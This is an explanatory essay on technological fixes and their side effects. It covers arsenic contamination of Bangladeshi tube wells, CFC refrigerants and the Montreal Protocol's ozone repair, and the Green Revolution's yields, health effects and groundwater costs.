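The arsenic occurs naturally in iron and manganese minerals in the sediments that rivers laid down in the Bengal delta over thousands of years. *Sea level rise from climate change is expected to increase the release* (Frisbie, Mitchell and Molla, 2024) explains how it gets into the groundwater. Floodwater and flooded rice fields keep air out of the ground, and microbes use up the remaining oxygen. Without oxygen, arsenic changes from arsenate, which mostly stays in the sediment, to arsenite, which dissolves. The iron minerals can also dissolve and release more arsenic. In 83 wells sampled across the country in 1997, arsenic was higher where dissolved oxygen was lower.

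Older and deeper layers are mostly free of arsenic, and the shallow contamination is patchy. An estimated 88 percent of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of an uncontaminated one. Arsenic has no taste or smell, so only a chemical test can show which wells are contaminated.

Such a test was available. The World Health Organization (WHO) had suggested a limit for arsenic in drinking water in 1958, before the programme began, and tightened it in 1963 to 50 micrograms per litre. That is still the Bangladeshi standard, though the WHO guideline is now 10. The tube well satisfied Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules, including the one about uncontroversial criteria for success, but the programme used germs as its proxy for whether water was safe, which left out the arsenic in groundwater.

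British geologists surveyed groundwater in Bangladesh in 1992 without testing for arsenic, although researchers had suspected it in tube wells in neighbouring West Bengal as early as 1978. Binod Sutradhar, a Bangladeshi with arsenic poisoning, sued the research council responsible for the survey and lost in the House of Lords (*Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, 2006). According to the judgment, he would have had great difficulty showing that it was negligent not to question "the current orthodoxy that it was unnecessary to test". If that was the orthodoxy, the whole profession was at fault rather than one survey team.

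### From first detection to national testing

Scientists first detected arsenic in Bangladeshi tube wells in 1987, found high levels near the Indian border in 1993, and identified the first patients in 1994. The WHO knew of the problem from 1994 but did not declare it a "major public health issue" until 1997. The World Bank approved $32.4 million in 1998, and the government began its mass testing campaign in 1999, twelve years after the first detection.

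The delay did harm because people kept building wells. More than two thirds of the wells in use in 2000 were built after 1991. Some replaced older wells, but many families must have spent their savings on a contaminated well after scientists knew of the danger. Caldwell and his co-authors found that testers had still reached only about 3 percent of wells by early 2000.

### How many people drank it, and how many died

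The British Geological Survey's national survey led to an estimate that 21 million people were drinking water with arsenic above the Bangladeshi limit and 42 million were drinking water with arsenic above the WHO guideline. The government later raised these figures to 30 million and 70 million.

Deaths are harder to estimate, because arsenic kills slowly and through common diseases, and Bangladesh had no national system for registering deaths. In the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2000, Smith and colleagues cited an estimate of at least 100,000 people with symptoms and suggested there might be many more. They also warned, based on experience in other countries, that about one in ten people who drank very heavily contaminated water for long enough might eventually die of cancers it caused. Few wells were that contaminated; in 43 affected districts, 3 percent of tested wells contained more than 500 micrograms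 of arsenic per litre.

The first large cohort study, the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study, enrolled about 12,000 adults in Araihazar, a district near Dhaka. After a decade, mortality was nearly 70 percent higher in the most exposed quarter of participants, according to UChicago Medicine's *Deadly effect of arsenic in drinking water measured in massive study*. The researchers attributed about a fifth of all deaths in the cohort to arsenic. Buchmann and her co-authors object that clean wells in Araihazar were concentrated in richer villages, where households had 42 percent more assets, so poverty may explain some of the extra deaths.

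Two epidemiological studies have attributed about 6 percent of all deaths in Bangladesh to past arsenic exposure. Lokuge and colleagues estimated that arsenic caused 0.3 percent of the total disease burden, measured in lost years of healthy life rather than deaths, compared with 7 to 12 percent for diarrhoea. Their arsenic estimate is probably too low, because they counted only diseases with strong causal evidence at the time, and most of the cohort evidence came later.

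### What happened when people's exposure fell

In November 2025, Fen Wu of New York University and colleagues published a longer study of the same Araihazar cohort in *JAMA*. According to HealthDay's *reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality*, it covers 10,977 people who enrolled in 2000–2002 and whose change in urinary arsenic the researchers could calculate. They took urine samples at enrolment and at up to five later visits, the last in 2018, and tracked deaths until 2022. Arsenic in urine is a better measure of exposure than arsenic in the nearest well, because it reflects what a person swallowed from any source.

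Average urinary arsenic fell from 283 to 132 micrograms per gram of creatinine, a waste product that researchers use to correct for how dilute a sample is. Each fall of 200 micrograms was associated with 22 percent lower mortality from chronic disease, 20 percent lower from cancer and 23 percent lower from heart disease, according to NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025), a summary by the US agency that funded the work. People whose exposure fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose exposure stayed high. Their mortality was about the same as that of people whose exposure had always been low. The risk of death rose among people whose exposure increased.

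The researchers did not randomly assign people to keep or change their wells. They adjusted for age, sex, education, body mass, smoking and socioeconomic status, but people who reduced their exposure may also have been more careful about their health, or have had money for a new well and a doctor. Illness might distort the measurement too, since people who lose muscle produce less creatinine, which inflates their arsenic reading. The study therefore can't prove that switching wells halves mortality, but it makes a large benefit likely, because the researchers tracked individuals over time, the risk rose and fell with the dose, and arsenic is a known cause of several of these diseases. Children may recover less, and Columbia Magazine describes the effects of early exposure on the developing brain as probably permanent.

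### Red wells, green wells and deep wells

The repair began with testers checking about five million wells with field kits and painting 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. Safe and unsafe wells were so close together that many families only had to walk to a neighbour's pump. Wu and colleagues (2011) estimate that testing led 30 to 50 percent of households with a contaminated shallow well to switch. The measure was as much social as technical, because it depended on people believing the test and on neighbours sharing their water.

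Where there was no green well nearby, the main alternative was a deep well, usually drilled to more than 150 metres. A deep well cost about $800, compared with $200 for a shallow one. Most families couldn't afford that, so governments and charities paid for tens of thousands of shared community wells.

In Araihazar, testing, switching and new wells together reduced the average arsenic in the wells people used by about 70 percent, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Lower Arsenic in Drinking Water Reduces Death Risk*. But elsewhere, among people in the 2000 survey who had stopped drinking from a marked well, 45 percent had gone back to surface water, 34 percent used another ordinary well and 21 percent had found a deep one. By then, ponds were dirtier than before, because villagers had stopped protecting water they no longer drank.

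### Did leaving the shallow wells kill children?

Buchmann, Field, Glennerster and Hussam looked for this harm in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district in the south. They tested the shallow well nearest to each of 2,862 households and compared 12,277 children born there between 1980 and 2007. Contamination varies almost at random within a village, so households with a contaminated well should otherwise resemble neighbours with clean wells. If abandoning contaminated wells was harmful, deaths in the two groups should have diverged only after the campaign.

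Before 2000, child mortality was almost the same in both groups. Afterwards, a child in a household with a contaminated well was 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before age five, an increase of 46 percent. The increase was largest in households with no deep well within 400 metres and was not measurable where deep wells were plentiful. This pattern supports the explanation that children died because their families drank from ponds or stored water for longer, giving dirty hands and cups more time to contaminate it.

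The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error implies a range of roughly 13 to 80 percent, and the increase in deaths before the first birthday, taken alone, could be due to chance. If diarrhoea caused a quarter of child deaths, deaths from it would have had to almost triple to raise the total by 46 percent, whereas Lokuge and colleagues had predicted a 20 percent rise in the risk of diarrhoea. However, a study described in Ideas for India's *water quality awareness and behaviour change* found that infant health improved.

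Buchmann and her co-authors suggested that young children, at least, might be better off drinking from contaminated shallow wells if no equally germ-free source was nearby. They based this partly on adult deaths in households with contaminated wells, which were no higher than in other households before 2000 but 27 percent higher afterwards. They attributed the increase to households switching away from those wells. Arsenic could also explain it, because many of these adults had been drinking well water for only ten or twenty years by 2000, and arsenic cancers can take more than twenty years to appear. The 2025 cohort results are further evidence that arsenic harmed adults.

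Switching to a neighbour's shallow well carries a different risk, that of drinking water contaminated by sewage. Low-arsenic shallow groundwater tends to lack the layer of fine sediment that often lies above high-arsenic groundwater and keeps sewage out. Wu and colleagues (2011) studied about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea at Matlab and found that the odds of above-average diarrhoea were 26 percent higher in family compounds with a very low-arsenic shallow well than in those with a high-arsenic one. However, they had few low-arsenic shallow wells to study and had to assume that families used the same well for years.

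Deep wells appear to avoid both dangers if they are close enough. *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (Goel, Ziade and colleagues, 2026) followed 22,744 households at Matlab in 2018 and 2019, recording at each visit which kind of well they used. After adjustment, diarrhoea among young children was 17 percent less common in households using deep wells (95 percent range 4 to 29 percent). Among families who fetched water from another compound, it was 30 percent less common. This doesn't refute the Barisal result, because the study compared deep wells with shallow wells, not with ponds, and measured diarrhoea rather than deaths. An earlier study at Matlab had also found that people walked only about 63 metres to their preferred deep well.

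### A mistake, or a good fix without monitoring?

A rough calculation can't settle whether the wells prevented more loss of life than they caused. They prevented at most about 23 infant deaths from diarrhoea per 1,000 births. If arsenic caused 6 percent of deaths indefinitely, it would eventually kill about 60 in every 1,000 people, but most would be adults, who lose far fewer years of life than infants do. Neither figure includes the great deal of work the wells saved women. The wells shifted harm from children to adults and from the 1970s to later decades, and it fell on rural families who had no way to detect the arsenic.

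The more important comparison is with the same programme plus testing. Even in the 43 affected districts, about two thirds of tested wells met the national limit. Had the agencies tested each new well, they could have kept most of them and closed or deepened the rest. Even a modest sample in the early 1980s would have revealed the problem before the boom in private drilling. The programme was therefore a good fix that lacked monitoring, which is a serious criticism because an arsenic limit already existed and a warning had come from across the border.

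Monitoring would not have been enough without another source of safe water. In Barisal, painting contaminated wells red appears to have done harm where officials had not first provided a deep well within reach, so placing deep wells was as important as testing the old ones. The International Growth Centre (2026) reports that many public wells still don't go to the villages with the most arsenic, because local politicians and officials choose sites with little regard to need and influential residents capture the wells. Its researchers are now piloting an online map of contamination for the officials who choose the sites.

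## Refrigerants, the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

A refrigerator removes heat by evaporating a fluid, the refrigerant, inside the cabinet and condensing it outside. In the 1920s the usual refrigerants were ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, all toxic, and leaks killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley, an American chemist who had developed leaded petrol for General Motors, led the search for something safer. He and his colleagues chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle.

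By the standards of the day, CFCs were an excellent technological fix. They made refrigerators safe without requiring owners to do anything, and they were so stable that manufacturers also put them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. But this stability allowed CFCs to reach the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. Each later group of refrigerants reduced the main harm of its predecessors but introduced a new hazard.

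| Refrigerant and period of adoption | Problem it reduced | New or remaining hazard | When scientists recognised the hazard | First international limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1930s | Poisoning and fire | Ozone loss and warming | 1970s | 1989 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), mainly 1990s as substitutes | Most of the ozone loss | Some ozone loss and warming | Before the switch | 1996 |
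| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), 1990s | Ozone loss | Warming | Before the switch | 2019 |
| Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), 2010s | Most of the warming | Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) and leaks of raw materials | TFA before the switch, the scale of the leaks afterwards | None for TFA |

Only the damage from CFCs came as a surprise. Scientists knew the main hazards of the later refrigerants before manufacturers adopted them widely, and governments accepted these refrigerants as less harmful than the ones they replaced.

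### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs neither dissolve in rain nor react with much in the lower air, so they last for decades and slowly drift upwards. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone in two steps:

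Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with more ozone. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. A ring of winter wind, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the less reactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine, which destroys much of the ozone within weeks and creates the ozone hole.

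### From the 1974 warning to the ozone hole

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and he saw no conceivable hazard in them. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They had calculated this but had not measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers disputed it. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFCs in spray cans, but other uses kept growing.

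In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s, far more than anyone had predicted. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its processing software had flagged them as suspect. Farman's team could recognise the change because researchers at Halley had measured ozone in much the same way since the 1950s.

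The warning came 44 years after Midgley's demonstration, and the discovery of the hole came 55 years after it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate simulations to estimate that scientists with today's satellites could have detected the damage as early as 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, and CFCs were still a minor contributor. The total amount of ozone overhead did not change detectably in the 1950s, so even a good network of ground stations measuring only that total would have missed the damage.

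No safety test available in 1930 would have revealed what CFCs do in the stratosphere, whereas a test and a limit for arsenic existed before the wells in Bangladesh were drilled. Long-running measurements and scientists curious about where a seemingly harmless gas goes were the only practical protection against CFCs.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It limits how much of each listed substance a country produces and consumes. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can enforce the limits at a few chemical factories and customs posts instead of regulating millions of refrigerator owners.

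The first limits were too weak to solve the problem, since they only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. But the parties could tighten the limits, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries, while developing countries had until 2010. For HCFCs, the deadlines are 2020 for rich countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment.

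The parties tightened the treaty quickly because they could speed up the phase-out of a substance already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party after six months without a new round of ratification. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

Expert panels report to the parties at least every four years. One panel, jointly sponsored by the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), covers the science. Another covers the effects on health and the environment, and a third covers technology and costs. Many members of the third panel have come from the industries concerned, so the parties hear what is feasible from engineers who would have to do it.

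The treaty also bars members from trading the listed substances with non-members. A country that refused to join would lose access to most suppliers and customers, and every country has now joined. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching for poorer countries. An executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*.

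The treaty's technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, calls this adequate, although it is 41 to 57 percent of the panel's estimate.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

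The Ozone Secretariat says the treaty has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Their concentration over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because the main CFCs last for decades or longer and old equipment still leaks them.

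The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, although the amount of chlorine can hardly have changed in between. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the larger hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak.

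Measurements at particular heights are better evidence of recovery. Guan and colleagues report that ozone in the upper stratosphere rose between 2005 and 2019 by about ten times as much as natural variation would explain. They found no significant worldwide recovery in the lower stratosphere. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that total ozone outside the polar regions was still 2 percent below its 1964–1980 average in 2017–2020 and had been rising by about 0.3 percent a decade. The paper also simulates rapid growth in rocket launches and estimates that it would reduce ozone by 0.29 percent, or about a decade of recovery at that rate.

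The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, WMO reports. The 2040 date is sooner than the sixty-plus years needed to close a 2 percent gap at 0.3 percent a decade, because some ozone had already been lost by 1980 and the models project that other gases, including carbon dioxide, will add ozone. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full text is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

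To estimate what the treaty prevented, scientists simulate a "world avoided" in which CFC production keeps growing. In the best-known simulation, which Newman and colleagues published in 2009, production grows by 3 percent a year, and two thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty and its later changes will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These figures probably overstate the treaty's effect, because governments would be unlikely to let CFC production grow for eighty years as the ozone layer collapsed and skin cancer rose sharply. Newman's 2026 comparison with the 2000 peak is more cautious, but it leaves out the growth in emissions that the treaty prevented before 2000. The benefit was very large under any plausible assumption, though nobody can estimate it precisely.

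### How air monitoring exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production of it after 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year as less of it leaked from old foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11. Their data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

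Within two months, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government increased inspections and penalties. By 2019, worldwide emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

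The episode is good evidence that independent measurement can catch what national reports miss. But detection took about six years, and scientists could not confidently locate the rest of the increase because large parts of the world had, and still have, no suitable stations. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions likewise don't match what countries report. The existing network is shrinking, and *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

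### HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HCFCs contain hydrogen as well as chlorine, which makes them less stable than CFCs. Most of the gas breaks down in the lower air, so less chlorine reaches the ozone layer. HCFCs were a stopgap, and the parties set end dates for them early. HFCs contain no chlorine and do practically no direct damage to ozone, but many warm the climate more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

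The switch to HFCs helped the climate too, because CFCs warm it even more strongly. But by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year, as HFCs replaced the older gases and more people bought air conditioners, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

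After seven years of negotiation, the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 that added HFCs to the treaty. Rich countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut by 80 percent by 2045, while a smaller group starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 percent by 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

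One year's fall is encouraging but does not establish a trend. The Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C, taken from the 2022 assessment. These estimates depend on how much HFC use would have grown without the amendment. The European Union had restricted HFCs before Kigali, and other governments might have followed without a treaty.

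### HFOs: leaking raw materials and the dispute over TFA

HFOs have a double bond between two carbon atoms that makes them break down within days or weeks, so they cause very little direct warming. The best known, HFO-1234yf, has replaced an HFC in the air conditioning of most new cars in Europe and the United States. The manufacture of HFOs and their breakdown products each have a drawback.

Some producers make HFOs from carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-22, both of which destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol exempts such raw materials, or feedstocks, because factories are supposed to convert them into other chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) explains that the negotiators expected feedstock use to decline and only 0.5 percent to escape. Instead, use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes. Leaks are therefore nearly twenty times what they would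 have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent had escaped. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*.

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that leaks at this rate could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. *Study finds leakage of CCl4 used as HFO feedstock could delay ozone* gives the new date as about 2073. This is much later than the official date of 2040, presumably because it refers to the return of chlorine and bromine to their 1980 levels, which will take longer than the return of ozone itself. HFOs cause only part of the delay, since companies also use ozone-depleting feedstocks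 to make other products. The 99.5 percent phase-out is therefore a proxy that overstates progress, because it leaves out the exempt uses that have been growing.

The second drawback is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). HFO-1234yf turns almost entirely into TFA in the air, and rain carries it into rivers, soil and groundwater. Ordinary water treatment doesn't remove TFA at a useful rate, and scientists know of no natural process that does. Several pesticides and medicines also produce TFA, so banning HFOs would not stop the pollution.

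The treaty's own environmental effects panel has judged the risk from refrigerants to be minimal through 2100, because the TFA concentrations it expects are far below those that harm organisms in tests. Animals also excrete TFA fairly quickly. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues disagree in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (2024), arguing that TFA is building up in rain, drinking water and plants, and that nobody will be able to remove it if it turns out to be harmful.

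In 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, partly because rabbits given high doses had offspring with malformed eyes. People swallow far less TFA than those rabbits did, so the result shows a possible hazard rather than a present danger. Germany's guideline for drinking water has been 60 micrograms per litre. The Dutch guideline is 2.2, because Dutch scientists estimated TFA's toxicity by comparing it with a related chemical that is better studied and more harmful. A much wider proposed restriction on persistent fluorinated chemicals would cover HFOs, and the European Chemicals Agency planned to finish evaluating it during 2026.

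The two sides disagree more about how to treat a substance that accumulates than about today's exposure. TFA in drinking water is probably not making people ill now, but CFCs were probably not yet causing skin cancer in 1950 either. Long-term studies of low doses would be far more useful before HFOs spread to most of the world's cooling equipment than afterwards.

### Why the repair worked, and how unusual it was

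The treaty had several advantages. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Replacements would let consumers keep their refrigerators and spray cans, and DuPont could sell some of them. The company had fought regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986. Every important gas also lasts long enough to mix through the atmosphere, so a few good monitoring stations can check the global total.

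Self-interest also helped. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected to prevent so much skin cancer by cutting CFCs that doing so would have been worthwhile even if it had acted alone. Under most environmental treaties, acting alone is not worthwhile because each country bears the cost of its own cuts and gains only a small part of the benefit.

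Ready substitutes only partly explain why governments acted. In 1987, spray cans had alternatives to CFCs, but refrigerators and electronics largely did not. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the technology panel, whose engineers kept finding that users could give up CFCs sooner than expected. Some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or not clean them at all. A firm deadline gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and each success made the next deadline easier to accept.

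The treaty's design was therefore important, but conditions also favoured it. Few other problems combine concentrated production, cheap replacements and a pollutant that outsiders can measure, which limits how far the same design would suit other technologies. Replacing the refrigerants was itself a technological fix, because it changed what was inside the refrigerator without requiring owners to change their habits, though it took a law to make manufacturers adopt the replacements.

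The treaty has been less successful at preventing replacement refrigerants from creating new hazards. One way to do this is to return to older substances whose dangers are well understood. In 1993 Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer introduced a household refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, which are flammable but don't harm ozone, cause very little warming and produce no TFA. Modern versions hold only a few dozen grams in a well-sealed circuit, so the fire risk is small, and they now dominate the European market. Large air conditioners are harder to convert because they hold enough refrigerant to fuel a serious fire.

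## The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and later other crops through Asia, Latin America and parts of Africa from the mid-1960s. Its backers wanted to prevent famine in poor countries with fast-growing populations, and during the Cold War they also hoped that better harvests would prevent rural revolutions. The seeds were a technological fix because they offered a way to grow more food without redistributing land, though governments also spent heavily to support their use. They greatly increased harvests and probably saved millions of children's lives. In north-western India they also led farmers to pump out groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and the pumping continues decades after experts first warned against it.

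### Why the seeds needed fertiliser, water and public money

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and with a lot of fertiliser their ears become heavy and the stalks topple over. Breeders therefore developed short plants with stiff stalks. These can hold up a heavy ear and put more of their energy into grain, but they lose much of their advantage without fertiliser. Fertiliser needs water to reach the roots, and few farmers will buy it if a dry month could kill the crop. The new varieties also ripened sooner, so farmers could plant twice a year, but usually only where they could irrigate in the dry season. Dense, well-fed crops in the ground for most of the year suit insects, and farmers responded with pesticides.

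Public institutes did most of the breeding. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960, and a centre for wheat and maize followed in Mexico in 1967. The Mexican centre grew out of a programme in which the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug bred short wheats. American foundations and government aid agencies paid for both institutes. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that the rice institute's breeders made more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, whereas India's entire national programme had been making a few dozen. The institutes gave their varieties away, and farmers could save seed from the harvest and pass it to neighbours.

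*Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* reports that governments also invested heavily in infrastructure and markets. In India this meant canals, rural credit, cheap fertiliser and cheap electricity for pumps. From the mid-1960s the government also bought wheat and rice at a price it announced in advance. Without that guarantee, a farmer who had borrowed to buy fertiliser could be ruined if everyone had a good harvest and the price collapsed. *Seasonal effects of water quality* (Brainerd and Menon, 2014) reports that the share of India's wheat land under the new seeds rose from 4 percent in 1966–67 to 30 percent two years later, while nitrogen fertiliser use grew by 82 percent.

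### Yields, incomes and infant deaths

Within each of 90 countries, Gollin and colleagues compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops that did not yet have them. They could do this because the release dates differed. The new wheat and rice reached most developing countries in 1965, whereas improved barley, sorghum and millet arrived mainly in the 1980s. Comparing countries that adopted the seeds with countries that did not would be misleading, since a government that can run canals may do other things well too. Good weather or more tractors would help most of a country's crops in the same year, so they have little effect on the comparison within countries. Ten years after the first release, yields of the improved crops had risen 9 percent relative to the others, and after forty years, 75 percent.

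The country estimates weight each crop's gain by its share of the country's food output in 1961–64, before the new seeds arrived. If a crop that made up 60 percent of output gained 75 percent and the rest gained nothing, the predicted gain would be 45 percent. The actual average gain by 2010 was 44 percent. This figure includes the effect of the extra fertiliser and water that farmers gave a crop because its new varieties responded well to them, so it is closer to the combined effect of seed, fertiliser and water than to the effect of the seed alone.

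Countries that grew more of the improved crops also became richer. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have reduced income per person in the developing world by 17 percent in 2010. The delay would also have added 223 million people, because birth rates fell faster where yields rose. These estimates are less secure than those for yields. Income had grown at similar rates in the two groups of countries before 1965, but some rice growers, such as South Korea, later grew rich for reasons largely unrelated to rice. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) notes that the economist Jacob Moscona used a similar design and found no evidence of a gain in national income.

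Von der Goltz and colleagues studied infant mortality using the birth histories of mothers in 37 countries, covering about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000. Few countries recorded which villages planted the new seeds, so the researchers estimated each village's use of them from crop maps and national adoption rates. Suppose half of a village's cropland is under rice and half under millet, and modern varieties cover 60 percent of the country's rice area but none of its millet. The estimate for that village is 30 percent. The researchers compared children born in the same place at different times, after subtracting the national trend so that a nationwide vaccination campaign could not explain the result.

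They conclude that the seeds reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18 percent of births to 8 percent over the period, so the seeds would account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* estimates that this amounts to 3 to 6 million infant deaths avoided each year by 2000, assuming that the 37 countries are typical of the rest of the developing world.

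Rice and wheat villages might also have got roads and clinics sooner than millet villages, but the result held in analyses that adjusted for distance from cities, compared only siblings, or used adoption rates from neighbouring countries. The estimated benefit is large in South Asia, but there is no clear effect once Cambodia and the Philippines are added to the group. Boys gained more than girls overall. Girls did benefit in countries where nearly as many girls as boys went to school, which suggests that elsewhere some families gave sons more of the extra food or care.

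### Farm chemicals in the water

Fertiliser that crops don't absorb can wash into rivers and wells. Brainerd and Menon used the farming calendar to estimate its effect on Indian children. Northern states sow wheat in winter, while southern and eastern states mostly sow rice in summer, so children conceived in the same month in different states are exposed to different amounts. They used the sowing months and the area planted to predict contamination, partly because officials may have put monitoring stations where the water was already bad. A 10 percent higher level of farm chemicals in the month of conception raised infant mortality by 4.6 percent, which at the average rate is about three or four extra deaths per 1,000 births. Most of these deaths came in the first month of life.

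The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The measure counts how many of seven substances exceeded American drinking-water limits across a whole state, and two of them, fluoride and chromium, have important sources besides fertiliser. More planting also means more fieldwork, and women do over half of India's farm labour, so exhaustion in early pregnancy could produce the same pattern. Contamination by this measure rose 56 percent between 1992 and 2005. If the estimate is right, that rise would have increased infant mortality by about a quarter, which seems too much for a period in which infant mortality fell substantially.

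The two health studies are compatible. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimated the net effect of the seeds in each place, including any harm from the chemicals farmers used with them. If Brainerd and Menon are right, the same seeds with less wasted fertiliser would have saved more children. Brainerd and Menon also cite researchers who blame India's large fertiliser subsidies for overuse.

### Which farmers gained

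Farmers with irrigated wheat or rice gained first and most. Those who grew millet, sorghum or cassava waited longer for smaller improvements, which is one reason Africa gained less than Asia. Some farmers who couldn't use the new seeds lost income, because bigger harvests elsewhere lowered the price of what they sold. Lower prices also helped city dwellers and landless labourers, who buy their food.

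*The Brazilian Green Revolution* reports that the technology generally increased economic inequality. It says American aid helped large farms buy fertiliser in Brazil, where a few owners already held much of the land. But Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy, who surveyed villages in southern India before and after the seeds spread, found in 1991 that small farmers and landless labourers had also gained. The results seem to have depended largely on who could get water and credit when the seeds arrived.

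Future farmers may also have lost some protection against crop disease. Asian farmers reduced the area planted with traditional varieties from 156 million hectares to 19 million, according to *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*. Breeders draw on those varieties when a new disease appears, and seed banks preserve only part of what farmers maintained in their fields.

### Do higher yields spare land?

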